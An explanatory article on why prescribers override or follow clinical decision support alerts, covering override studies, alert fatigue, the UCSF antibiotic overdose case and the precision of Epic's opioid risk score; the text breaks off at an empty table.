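# Why prescribers dismiss or over-trust risk alerts in clinical decision support

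## What happens when an alert appears during prescribing

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is making a decision. For prescribers, it mostly takes the form of alerts, which are messages that appear on the screen when something in the order or the patient's record triggers a rule or a risk score. An alert may concern two drugs that interact harmfully, an allergy, a high dose, a missing blood test or the patient's estimated chance of some future harm. Alerts appear in the electronic health record, the program that stores a patient's notes, test results and medication list and that doctors use to write orders. Fewer than one in ten American hospitals had an electronic health record in 2008, but three in four did by 2015, according to *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements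 in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020).

Prescribers override most of the alerts they see. Often they are right to, because the alert isn't relevant to the patient, but sometimes they are wrong. One reason it is hard to tell these cases apart is the way a prescription moves through the software.

### One prescription, from order to signature

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, for a woman recovering from knee surgery. The patient already takes lorazepam for anxiety, her kidneys work poorly, and years ago she told a nurse that codeine, another opioid, made her feel sick. The nurse entered codeine on her allergy list.

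The first alert can appear before the doctor has ordered anything. When a patient comes in about her knee, opening her record may bring up a prompt about a vaccination. Kwan and colleagues use the word "ambush" for this sort of decision support, which tends to appear when it is irrelevant to the doctor's current task.

The doctor then picks oxycodone from a list. The software checks it against the patient's allergies and current medicines using a knowledge base, a large table of facts about drugs. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) describes how a single national database in the Netherlands supplies doses and interactions to every prescribing system. Van der Sijs was the project leader for the prescribing system at a Rotterdam university hospital, and began her research after doctors there complained of too many useless alerts and admitted that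 they often overrode them unread. For the knee patient, the old codeine entry may set off an allergy alert because the two drugs are closely related, even though the entry records nausea, which is a side effect and not an allergy. The lorazepam sets off an interaction alert because both drugs can slow breathing.

The doctor then enters the dose and frequency. The software can check these against the usual range and, if it has access to laboratory results, against the patient's kidney function. Some systems hold certain alerts back until the doctor signs the order, or show them again at that point. If the hospital has an opioid overdose risk score, it may also appear at some point during this process.

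The prescriber typically sees the names of the drugs, a few lines about the danger, perhaps a level of seriousness, and buttons to cancel the order, change it or continue. Systems vary widely in how hard they make it to continue. Van der Sijs describes systems that require a password or a reason to override the most dangerous alerts, systems that let the prescriber click them away, and one English hospital where nobody could override a penicillin allergy alert.

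Alerts are only as reliable as the data they use. If the patient's medicine list is out of date, the doctor gets a warning about a drug the patient no longer takes. If the doctor types the order as free text instead of selecting the drug from a menu, the software has nothing to match, so no alert appears, however dangerous the order is.

Van der Sijs and her co-authors drew the rest of the process as a chain of yes-or-no steps: whether the situation is dangerous, whether an alert appears, and whether the doctor reads it, understands it, judges that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and presses the intended button. A dangerous order can get through at any of these steps. The chain also includes a medication error that people tend to forget, in which the order was fine but a wrong alert led the doctor to cancel a treatment the patient needed.

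### Fixed rules, reminders and risk scores

The allergy, interaction and dose alerts in this example all come from fixed rules. If the record contains A and the order contains B, the message appears for every patient with those entries. Such rules also flag duplicate orders, drugs unsuitable for a patient with certain other illnesses, and drugs that call for a blood test. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Interaction, dose and laboratory result alerts each featured in 25 of the studies, and many studies tested several types.

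Reminders about recommended care use similar rules to point out something missing, even when the order itself is fine. When a doctor prescribes an opioid, a reminder might suggest adding naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose.

A risk score is an estimated probability, or a ranking, of a future harm for one patient. Increasingly, these scores come from machine learning, in which software finds the combinations of age, diagnoses, medicines and other factors that tended to precede the harm in many past records. A score triggers an alert only if it exceeds a cut-off that somebody has chosen. Suppose the model puts the knee patient's chance of an overdose in the coming year at 3%. Her doctor sees an alert if the cut-off is 2% but not if it is 5%. The number of alerts therefore depends partly on the cut-off the hospital chooses. Because overdose is rare, most patients above cut-offs like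 these will never have one.

Doctors might also respond differently to an overdose-risk alert than to a drug-interaction alert, because a pharmacist can look up whether oxycodone and lorazepam interact but nobody can look up whether a particular patient will overdose next year.

### What the software records

An *interruptive alert* is one that the prescriber must answer or close before continuing, such as a warning about lorazepam in a window that covers the order form. A *passive alert* requires no response. The same warning might appear as a coloured line beside the drug's name, and the prescriber could sign the order without touching it. Most research concerns interruptive alerts. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 56 tested only interruptive alerts and four tested only passive ones.

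An *override* means continuing with an order despite the alert, whether or not the prescriber read it. A doctor who reads the lorazepam warning, decides that the patient needs both drugs for three days and asks the nurses to watch her breathing has overridden the alert. A *dismissal* means closing or passing over an alert without weighing its content, as when a doctor hits "continue" by reflex while still thinking about the previous patient. These two doctors can leave the same entry in the log, which makes it hard for researchers to tell them apart. Surveys give some idea of how often prescribers ignore an alert's content. In one that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

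Asking prescribers why they override alerts yields limited information, because the reason is often missing or hard to interpret. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a 2022 study of two Saudi hospitals, covers about 4.4 million alerts, which arose at a rate of 323 for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Prescribers overrode 95% of them, and for 37.7% the log held no reason. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 7,098 interaction alerts from a hospital in Medina, of which doctors had overridden 92%. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Taken at face value, these reasons mean that doctors were accepting the advice in well over half of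 the overrides, but the log alone cannot show whether they were or had just picked the quickest option in the menu.

The last pair of terms describes the alerts. Suppose 1,000 patients receive opioids and the system shows an overdose alert for 100 of them. Ten of the 1,000 later overdose, and six of those ten had an alert.

- *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct: six out of 100, or 6%.
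- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients who come to harm that the system had flagged: six out of ten, or 60%.

Time shows which of a risk score's alerts were correct, but somebody has to judge the alerts from a fixed rule, and the standard they use matters. Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, count an alert as a true positive if it is relevant. That word can blur the difference between correct and useful, which van der Sijs and her co-authors keep separate. They call an alert appropriate if it is correct and current for the patient, even if it is of no use to the doctor. The lorazepam warning, for example, is true but doesn't help a doctor who has already planned around it. An alert is *decision-relevant* only if it could change what a reasonable prescriber would do for this patient now.

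### From paper reminders to overridden alerts

Computer alerts began as reminders printed on paper. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, tested whether a computer could make up for doctors' lapses of attention in an outpatient clinic. For instance, if a patient was taking a diuretic, the computer prompted the doctor to check the patient's potassium. According to Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, McDonald put 390 rules from the medical literature into the clinic's record system, which printed the relevant suggestions for each visit. One group of doctors in training got the reminders for about two months while another did not, and then the groups swapped.

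Both beginners and experienced doctors acted on the suggested points about twice as often when they had the reminders. McDonald concluded that the doctors had been overlooking things they already meant to do. Tang thought this was probably also why they accepted the computer so readily, since its rules matched their own intentions. Many of today's alerts are more awkward because they appear just after the doctor has made a decision and warn against it.

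By the early 2000s hospitals had moved such messages into the ordering software, and researchers had begun to report how often clinicians overrode them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg found 17 papers, only nine of which gave numbers. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The main exception was alerts about serious overdoses, which were overridden 27% of the time in the one hospital that reported them separately, so doctors were evidently not dismissing every alert. In another hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from roughly 50% to 75% over five years.

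Nine studies from a handful of hospitals, each with its own software and its own definition of a serious alert, are weak evidence for such a widely cited range, but later work has mostly confirmed it. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found rates as high as those of a decade earlier, despite intensive efforts to improve the commercial system it studied. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), still a preprint, gives the most recent pooled estimate, for drug interaction alerts only. It included 44 studies, 25 of which reported on how clinicians accepted or overrode alerts, and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average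 is a poor guide to any one hospital.

### Whether alerts improve prescribing

If clinicians override four in five interaction alerts, they still change the order in some way after roughly one in five. Trials suggest that these changes modestly improve care.

Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 controlled trials of all kinds of decision support, with more than 1.2 million patients. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the 68 trials that looked at prescribing, the average gain was 4.4 points. Results varied widely. In the top quarter of trials the improvement ranged from 10 to 62 points, and the researchers could not work out what distinguished those trials from the rest.

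In the review by Bell and colleagues, whose main search ran to September 2023, 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, but the result depended heavily on the type of study. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, as did 50 of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert went live or tracked it over time. In those 56 studies, a change that would have happened anyway can easily be mistaken for an effect of the alert, and only 12 of them accounted for seasonal swings. Counting positive studies also doesn't show how large the benefits were.

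The type of alert also seems to matter. In studies where the effect of a single type could be isolated, Bell and colleagues found that allergy alerts improved prescribing in 4 of 4 and laboratory alerts in 9 of 11. Interaction alerts, which had the 79.8% override rate, improved it in only 5 of 10. They cite mixed results for opioid alerts. Doctors prescribed naloxone more often in response to alerts in two studies, and alerts lowered opioid doses for eye conditions in another. But one study found no reduction in opioid prescribing, and one found no effect on prescribing opioids together with benzodiazepines such as lorazepam.

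There is much less evidence on patients' health. In the 30 trials that Kwan and colleagues found with clinical endpoints, such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. Bell and colleagues list 11 studies with patient outcomes, seven of which reported a benefit, including fewer falls and shorter stays in intensive care. One of the other four showed the risk of making an alert very difficult to override. The alert aimed to stop doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, others came off their warfarin by accident, and the researchers ended the trial early.

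## How many alerts are irrelevant, and how many dismissals are mistakes

An override rate doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes. Doctors at a group of outpatient clinics overrode 78% of the alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 93% of a sample of alerts, mostly about doses. Reviewers who checked the patients' records judged 71% of the clinic overrides to be wrong, but about 96% of the Seoul overrides to be right.

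The clinic figures come from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), which checked 289 overrides by 35 prescribers. The Seoul figures come from *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022). Override rates alone could not have shown that the Seoul doctors were mostly ignoring bad alerts while the clinic doctors were mostly ignoring good ones.

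### Four outcomes of an alert

To tell good overrides from bad ones, a reviewer has to know whether the alert was relevant as well as what the doctor did about it. That gives four possible outcomes. For the knee patient who needs oxycodone, they might look like this:

- *Relevant and followed.* An alert about her weak kidneys prompts the doctor to lower the dose.
- *Relevant and overridden.* The doctor clicks past the kidney alert and she gets too much of the drug.
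- *Irrelevant and overridden.* The doctor rightly carries on past the allergy alert about codeine.
- *Irrelevant and followed.* The doctor cancels the oxycodone because of the same allergy alert, and she goes home in pain.

Park and colleagues sorted alerts in this way, adapting McCoy and colleagues' 2012 framework. The software at their hospital, Samsung Medical Center, produced 39,286 passive alerts in the emergency department between August 2019 and June 2020, about one for every ten drug orders. The researchers picked 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, drew 382 cases at random, and had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the records.

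| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 |

In six more cases the alert was irrelevant, but the reviewers couldn't decide whether the doctor had responded correctly.

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant. This shows how few alerts can be relevant in the worst part of a system. It isn't an estimate for the whole system, because the researchers chose alerts that doctors tended to override and left out drug interactions.

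In the table, only 15 of the doctors' 355 overrides were mistakes, or about 4%. But those 15 were more than half of the 28 relevant alerts. The doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and only about 2% of the irrelevant ones, so they weren't ignoring everything. With only 28 relevant alerts, the true share overridden could easily be a good deal higher or lower.

Eight of the 21 alerts that doctors followed were irrelevant, so a hospital that counted every accepted alert as a success would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

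The study also found a problem with the logs that most override rates come from. Doctors often removed an order after an alert and then placed the same order again. The log recorded this as following the alert, but Park and colleagues counted it as an override if the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. The log showed that doctors had followed 182 of the 382 alerts, but at least 155 of those 182 were overrides by this definition. An earlier study by the same team, based only on logs, had put the hospital's override rate at 61.9%. Much of the difference between that rate and the 93% in this study seems to come from these repeat orders, though part of it comes from the choice of alerts and a change of drug database.

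### Opioid alerts in a Denver emergency department

Genco, Forster and colleagues (2015) provide the most direct evidence on opioids in *Clinically Inconsequential Alerts*. They reviewed the charts of 4,581 adults who came to a large academic emergency department on every fifth day between September 2012 and January 2013. They looked for adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine) and checked whether an alert had prevented one or could have done so.

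Doctors overrode 96.3% of the opioid alerts. They were 1.35 times as likely to override an alert about an opioid as one about another drug, and among allergy alerts, the ratio was 2.24. Fourteen patients had an adverse drug event, eight of them from opioids, and the researchers judged that decision support could not have prevented any of these events.

The researchers thought that doctors had averted possible adverse events in 38 patients by accepting 46 of the alerts. But 98.9% of opioid alerts had no connection with any actual or averted adverse event. The doctors dealt with 4,692 opioid alerts in total, according to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch. Dividing that total by the 38 patients gives the study's best-known figure, more than 123 alerts for every adverse event prevented.

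The figure of 123 alerts per injury prevented is probably too low, because it depends on what would have happened if the doctor had not changed the order. Doctors overrode about 4,500 opioid alerts, and none of those overrides led to an adverse event that the software could have prevented. They accepted fewer than 200, and these supposedly averted 38 events. It seems more likely that many of the 38 patients would have been fine anyway than that the doctors were superb at picking out the dangerous orders. If so, the true number is well above 123.

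The finding of no preventable injuries among 4,500 overrides also has limits. It is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one injury per 1,500 overrides, a number a busy hospital would reach quickly. The study also assessed adverse events for emergency visits, so it has little bearing on an overdose at home months later, the outcome an opioid overdose risk score is meant to predict.

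### How often overrides are right

Denver and Seoul are both cases in which most overrides were sensible. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies published since 2000 and found a much more mixed picture. Override rates ran from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%. The results varied by type of alert:

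| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Some of these extremes come from unusual samples. For example, the 0% for interaction alerts is from a study that included only overrides for which intensive care doctors had chosen "inaccurate warning" from the menu as their reason. But in the broad pattern that recurs, doctors are usually right to override allergy alerts and much more often wrong to override alerts about kidney function and age.

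*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the alert types studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate and about 40% were mistakes. Overrides were appropriate in 98% of cases for duplicate drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, 26.4% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2% for alerts prompted by poor kidney function.

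An average of 60% is therefore not much use to anyone running such a system. The hospital could have switched off many of its duplicate-drug alerts at little risk, but its kidney alerts flagged real problems that doctors were failing to fix.

Prescribers who override many alerts can still be right most of the time. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers checked eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Among the rest, the most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure. Another was serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that can follow when two drugs both raise serotonin levels.

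The share of overrides that are wrong can mislead as badly as the override rate. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode only 2.3% of one group of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, but 86% of those overrides were wrong. Together, these figures give about two wrong overrides per 100 alerts, compared with about 55 per 100 for the kidney alerts that Cho and colleagues studied. The Boston doctors had followed nearly all the age-related alerts, so the few overrides were an unrepresentative group.

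These percentages can also change within one hospital. Poly and colleagues include two studies of intensive care at this hospital by Wong and colleagues. Reviewers judged 27% of the overrides of kidney alerts appropriate in the first study, which used data from 2009 to 2011, and 87.5% in the second, which used data from 2016 and 2017. Between the two periods, the hospital had replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial product. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no such alerts. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, so overriding them counted as appropriate. This raised the percentage, although the doctors' skill had probably not improved to match.

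### How reviewers judge an override

All these percentages depend on someone deciding afterwards whether the doctor was right. In most studies, doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses together write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier research and their own experience. Reviewers, most often pharmacists, then apply the criteria to the patient's chart. If two reviewers disagree, they discuss the case or ask a third.

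The criteria might count an override of an allergy alert as appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. In the later Boston study, reviewers also accepted reasonable doses of otherwise unsuitable drugs for dying patients when the aim was comfort.

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. The studies in the review by Poly and colleagues that reported kappa had values of 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent. The Seoul reviewers' kappa was only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. McCoy and colleagues, whose framework the Seoul team adapted, also found only "moderate" reliability on whether alerts were appropriate, with reviewers agreeing on 85% of 487 alerts, according to HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert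 overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*.

The low Seoul figures are partly due to how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two reviewers who each labelled 7% of alerts relevant at random would still agree on 87% of alerts, because both would call most of them irrelevant. If two reviewers with the same 7% rate actually agreed on 93%, kappa would be only about 0.46. The Seoul reviewers may therefore have agreed on the great majority of alerts, but their disagreements would matter most for the relevant ones, and there were only 28 of those.

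A high kappa means that reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but the criteria can still be too generous. Nanji and colleagues counted an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason was allowable under their framework. Other studies accepted "will monitor as recommended", the reason doctors often gave in the Medina hospital. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the doctors had monitored the patient.

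Reviewers can also be too harsh. They see only the chart, and the doctor may have known something that wasn't in it, such as that the patient had refused the alternative or was about to stop the other drug. There is no obvious way to tell whether reviewers err more by being too lenient or too harsh. Differences of a few percentage points between studies are probably not worth interpreting, but the gap between 2.2% and 98% in Nanji's hospital is hard to explain by lenient or strict reviewing.

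### Harm after wrong overrides

All five studies that compared patient outcomes in the review by Poly and colleagues found more adverse drug events after overrides judged inappropriate than after those judged appropriate, as we would expect if the reviewers' judgements were sound.

The most detailed study, the later one from Boston (Wong et al., 2018), examined 2,448 overridden alerts about doses, allergies, interactions, kidney function and age in six intensive care units. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Separate reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then looked for injuries from the drugs patients had received. They found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after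 an appropriate one. Patients also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer.

The sixfold figure needs careful interpretation because the reviewers were sure that the drug caused only four of the 56 events. The other 52 could have had another cause, as is often the case in critically ill patients. Also, 36 of the 56 events were a lengthened QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but isn't itself an injury that a patient would notice.

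The pharmacists considered the patient's starting QT interval when judging whether an override was appropriate. A patient whose interval is already long is more likely to cross the study's threshold for harm, whatever the doctor prescribes. Some of the link between inappropriate overrides and adverse events may therefore reflect the patients' starting risk. The study could not show that the overrides caused the adverse events or the extra days in intensive care.

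The possible consequences were still serious. One patient had a long QT interval on admission and received a new drug after a doctor overrode an interaction alert. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the override as a possible contributor.

Such injuries are uncommon in absolute terms. The earlier study by Wong's team covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of overrides were appropriate, and the team identified seven adverse drug events, according to *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, an American government website about patient safety. Here too, adverse events were more likely when the override was a mistake.

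### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

A single case can show how a relevant alert gets lost, but not how often. The best-known case occurred in 2013 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Robert Wachter, who built his book *The Digital Doctor* around it, was a senior physician. The patient was a teenage boy with a rare condition that causes repeated infections. *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* (The Doctor Weighs In) recounts that he was in hospital for a colonoscopy and took Septra, a common antibiotic. The correct dose was one pill, UCSF (2015) noted in an interview with Wachter, but the boy received 38½.

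The overdose began with a small error, which Wachter describes in the video *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* The doctor thought the order screen was set to milligrams, but it was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The doctor then clicked out of an overdose alert, and the pharmacist clicked out of a second one.

The pills that reached the ward filled half a cup. The nurse later told Wachter that she had thought "what a good kid he is" for taking them all, according to The World (2016). Hours later, the patient had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

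This alert was relevant in the Seoul table's terms, and two people overrode it in turn. Neither had any reason to want a 39-fold overdose, so it is hard to believe they weighed the warning and rejected it. Wachter blames the volume of alerts. In one month, doctors at UCSF received 30,000 and pharmacists 160,000, a combined total of more than 6,000 a day. O'Reilly's excerpt from *The Doctor*, Wachter's chapter about the prescriber, describes a young trainee who was constantly bothered by alerts. Even an order to give a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set one off.

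His explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from what the staff did and how many alerts they saw. A colleague who saw only a few alerts a day might also have clicked past this one because they were in a hurry or trusted the pharmacist to catch any error. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure whether people had become less responsive to alerts.

### Measuring alert fatigue

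*Alert fatigue* is a fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Hospitals and researchers often invoke it but almost never measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on how many alerts doctors received, how good the alerts were or how doctors responded. Only one gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

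The other reviews mostly reported figures that are easy to get from a log. Twelve of the 22 gave the number of alerts and ten gave override rates. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate, although detecting a fall in appropriate responses requires knowing which responses were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that this gap can lead hospitals to treat the wrong problem. Their example is a 2014 study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues. According to Poly's review, doctors in that study overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of interaction alerts. Of these overrides, 92% were appropriate for allergy alerts, but only 12% were for interaction alerts. Ray and colleagues reason that if the doctors had been worn down by alerts in general, they would have overridden every type at a similar rate, and the most relevant type would have had the most wrong overrides. The doctors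 may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, perhaps because those alerts described it badly.

Alert fatigue and misjudgment need different remedies. A hospital that suspects fatigue will try to show fewer interaction alerts by making the rules more specific. If doctors are instead misjudging the interactions, this may do little good and could remove warnings that some patients need. Explaining the severity of the interaction more clearly would probably help more.

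Comparing override rates across types of alert gives at most suggestive evidence about fatigue. The rates could differ because doctors tire of one kind of alert and keep reading another, but they could also differ because attentive doctors find some kinds more relevant than others.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by following one group of prescribers over time. Researchers would first establish a baseline, the share of alerts to which the prescribers respond appropriately, and then look for a statistically significant and lasting fall from it, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. A larger fall would indicate greater fatigue. Requiring the fall to last is meant to exclude a bad week or a winter rush. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it.

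The proposed measure needs a baseline from doctors who have not yet tired of alerts, and a hospital that has shown alerts for 15 years can get one only by following newly arrived doctors. A more basic problem is that when nearly all alerts are irrelevant, prescribers could stop reading them altogether and the measure would hardly change. In Seoul, doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the 382 alerts, but a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored between 91% and 93%.

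One fix is to track responses to relevant alerts only. By that measure, the Seoul doctors scored 46%, and a doctor who read nothing would score zero. But reviewers would first have to find the relevant alerts, and if these were as rare as in Seoul, they would have to go through about 14 charts for each one.

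## Why most alerts about rare harms are false alarms

A hospital can reduce irrelevant alerts from fixed rules by rewriting the rules, but no rewriting will stop risk scores from producing false alarms about rare harms. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who doesn't suffer the harm within the period the score covers. Few of a clinic's patients will overdose or become addicted to opioids in the coming year, and when a harm is rare, even a good score is wrong about most of the patients it flags.

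### Working out precision

Suppose that a harm affects 0.34% of patients in a year. This share is the *base rate*. A score flags 80% of the patients who will come to harm, which is its sensitivity. It also correctly leaves alone 80% of the patients who won't, which is its *specificity*. Among 100,000 patients:

- 340 come to harm, and the score flags 272 of them.
- 99,660 do not come to harm, and the score flags 19,932 of them anyway.

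That makes 20,204 alerts, of which 272 are correct, so the precision is about 1.3%. Only one alert in 74 would be correct.

When a harm is rare, a score with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is right in far fewer than 80% of its alerts. It wrongly flags 20% of unharmed patients, who outnumber harmed patients by almost 300 to 1, so there are almost 75 false alerts for every correct one.

The same calculation works for any score:

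precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are flagged and come to harm. The denominator adds the share who are flagged and don't, which gives the share of all patients with an alert. In the example, the result is 0.00272 ÷ (0.00272 + 0.19932), or 0.013.

If the score caught every patient who would come to harm, with nothing else changed, precision would rise only from 1.3% to 1.7%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would increase precision to 21%. If the score stayed the same but the harm affected 10% of patients, precision would be 31%. A developer can't change how common a harm is, so the main way to reduce false alarms is to raise specificity, usually by flagging only the patients with the highest scores.

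### Epic's opioid risk score

Epic Systems, which makes one of the most widely used electronic health records, took roughly this approach. In 2019 it developed a score for the risk that a patient will overdose on opioids or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). Hooker, Rossom and colleagues reported the first outside test of the score in *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026). They studied 704,764 adults without an existing diagnosis who had visited primary care clinics in three health systems between April 2021 and December 2022, and checked their records for either event over the next 12 months.

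| | Overdose or diagnosis | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

(The study's abstract gives four more patients without an event than its total allows. The table uses the numbers that add up.)

Of the 2,665 patients the score flagged, only 185 had an event (a precision of 6.9%), so most of its flags were false alarms. It also missed most of the patients it was meant to find, flagging only 185 of the 2,362 who had an event (a sensitivity of 7.8%).

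Flagged patients were about 21 times as likely as the average patient to have an event. But the average patient's chance was about 1 in 300, so a flagged patient's chance was still only 1 in 14. Among patients who weren't flagged, 0.31% had an event, compared with 0.34% of all patients, so a doctor learned almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

Overall accuracy does not show how many alerts are false alarms. The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but a score that never flagged anyone would have classified about 99.7% correctly.

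Error rates are also easy to mix up. Anson's article for Pain News Network, *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, gives the score a false positive rate of 92.2%, but that is the share of events the score missed. Of the patients it flagged, 93.1% were flagged wrongly. Statisticians usually reserve "false positive rate" for the share of event-free patients who were flagged, which was 0.35%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.35%, even though critics would be right that about 93% of flags were wrong.

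Epic had expected most flags to be wrong. It designed the score so that about one in ten flagged patients would have an event, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. A precision of 6.9% isn't far below that. Hooker, who was interviewed for the article, thinks even the intended number of false alarms is too high for clinical practice, because doctors want to know whether a tool will improve their decisions enough to be worth their time. She is more worried about the patients the score missed.

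Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. The study could count opioid use disorder only if a clinician had diagnosed it, and many people with the condition never get a diagnosis. But missed diagnoses are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms. Even if twice as many flagged patients had an event as the records show, 86% of the flags would still have been wrong.

Another weakness is that the score predicts overdoses and new diagnoses of opioid use disorder as a single outcome. It therefore excludes people who already have the disorder and cannot predict their overdoses, even though they are at obvious risk. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist whom Anson interviewed, also objects to combining the two because people can overdose without being addicted, sometimes while taking their medicine as prescribed.

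### Good ranking and bad alerts

Hooker and colleagues nonetheless describe the score's ability to tell patients apart as excellent, based on its *c-statistic* of 0.815. The c-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had an event had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect ranking would get 1, and random scores would get about 0.5.

A c-statistic of 0.815 means that the score ranks a patient who will have an event above one who won't about four times out of five. But the three health systems had 297 patients without an event for each patient with one. Because the score ranks 18.5% of pairs wrongly, the average patient who will have an event sits below 18.5% of the patients who won't, which is about 130,000 people. To flag this average patient, a hospital would have to flag most of those 130,000 as well.

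The c-statistic doesn't reflect the share of alerts that are false alarms, because it doesn't depend on the base rate or on where the hospital sets the cut-off. This makes it convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to what doctors will see.

The c-statistic also doesn't show whether the predicted percentages are right. A score is well *calibrated* if its predictions match what happens, so that about five in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% come to harm. If Epic divided every predicted risk by ten, the c-statistic would stay the same because the patients' order would not change, but the percentages would be badly wrong. Hooker and colleagues found that Epic's actual score was poorly calibrated and underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have an event. Doctors should therefore be wary of taking its percentages literally, even when it ranks patients roughly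 correctly.

Developers can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the predicted risks afterwards, so that they match the actual rates of harm more closely. This doesn't reduce false alarms if the hospital keeps flagging the same number of patients, because they will be more or less the same people.

### Moving the cut-off

Hospitals can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but they will then miss more patients. A rough calculation of this trade-off for Epic's opioid score assumes that the scores of patients who have an event and of patients who don't form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give a c-statistic of 0.815. At the specificity in the 2026 study, this predicts a sensitivity of 7.7%. The actual sensitivity was 7.8%, so the assumption seems good enough for estimating what would happen at other cut-offs.

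| Cut-off | Events flagged, of 2,362 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
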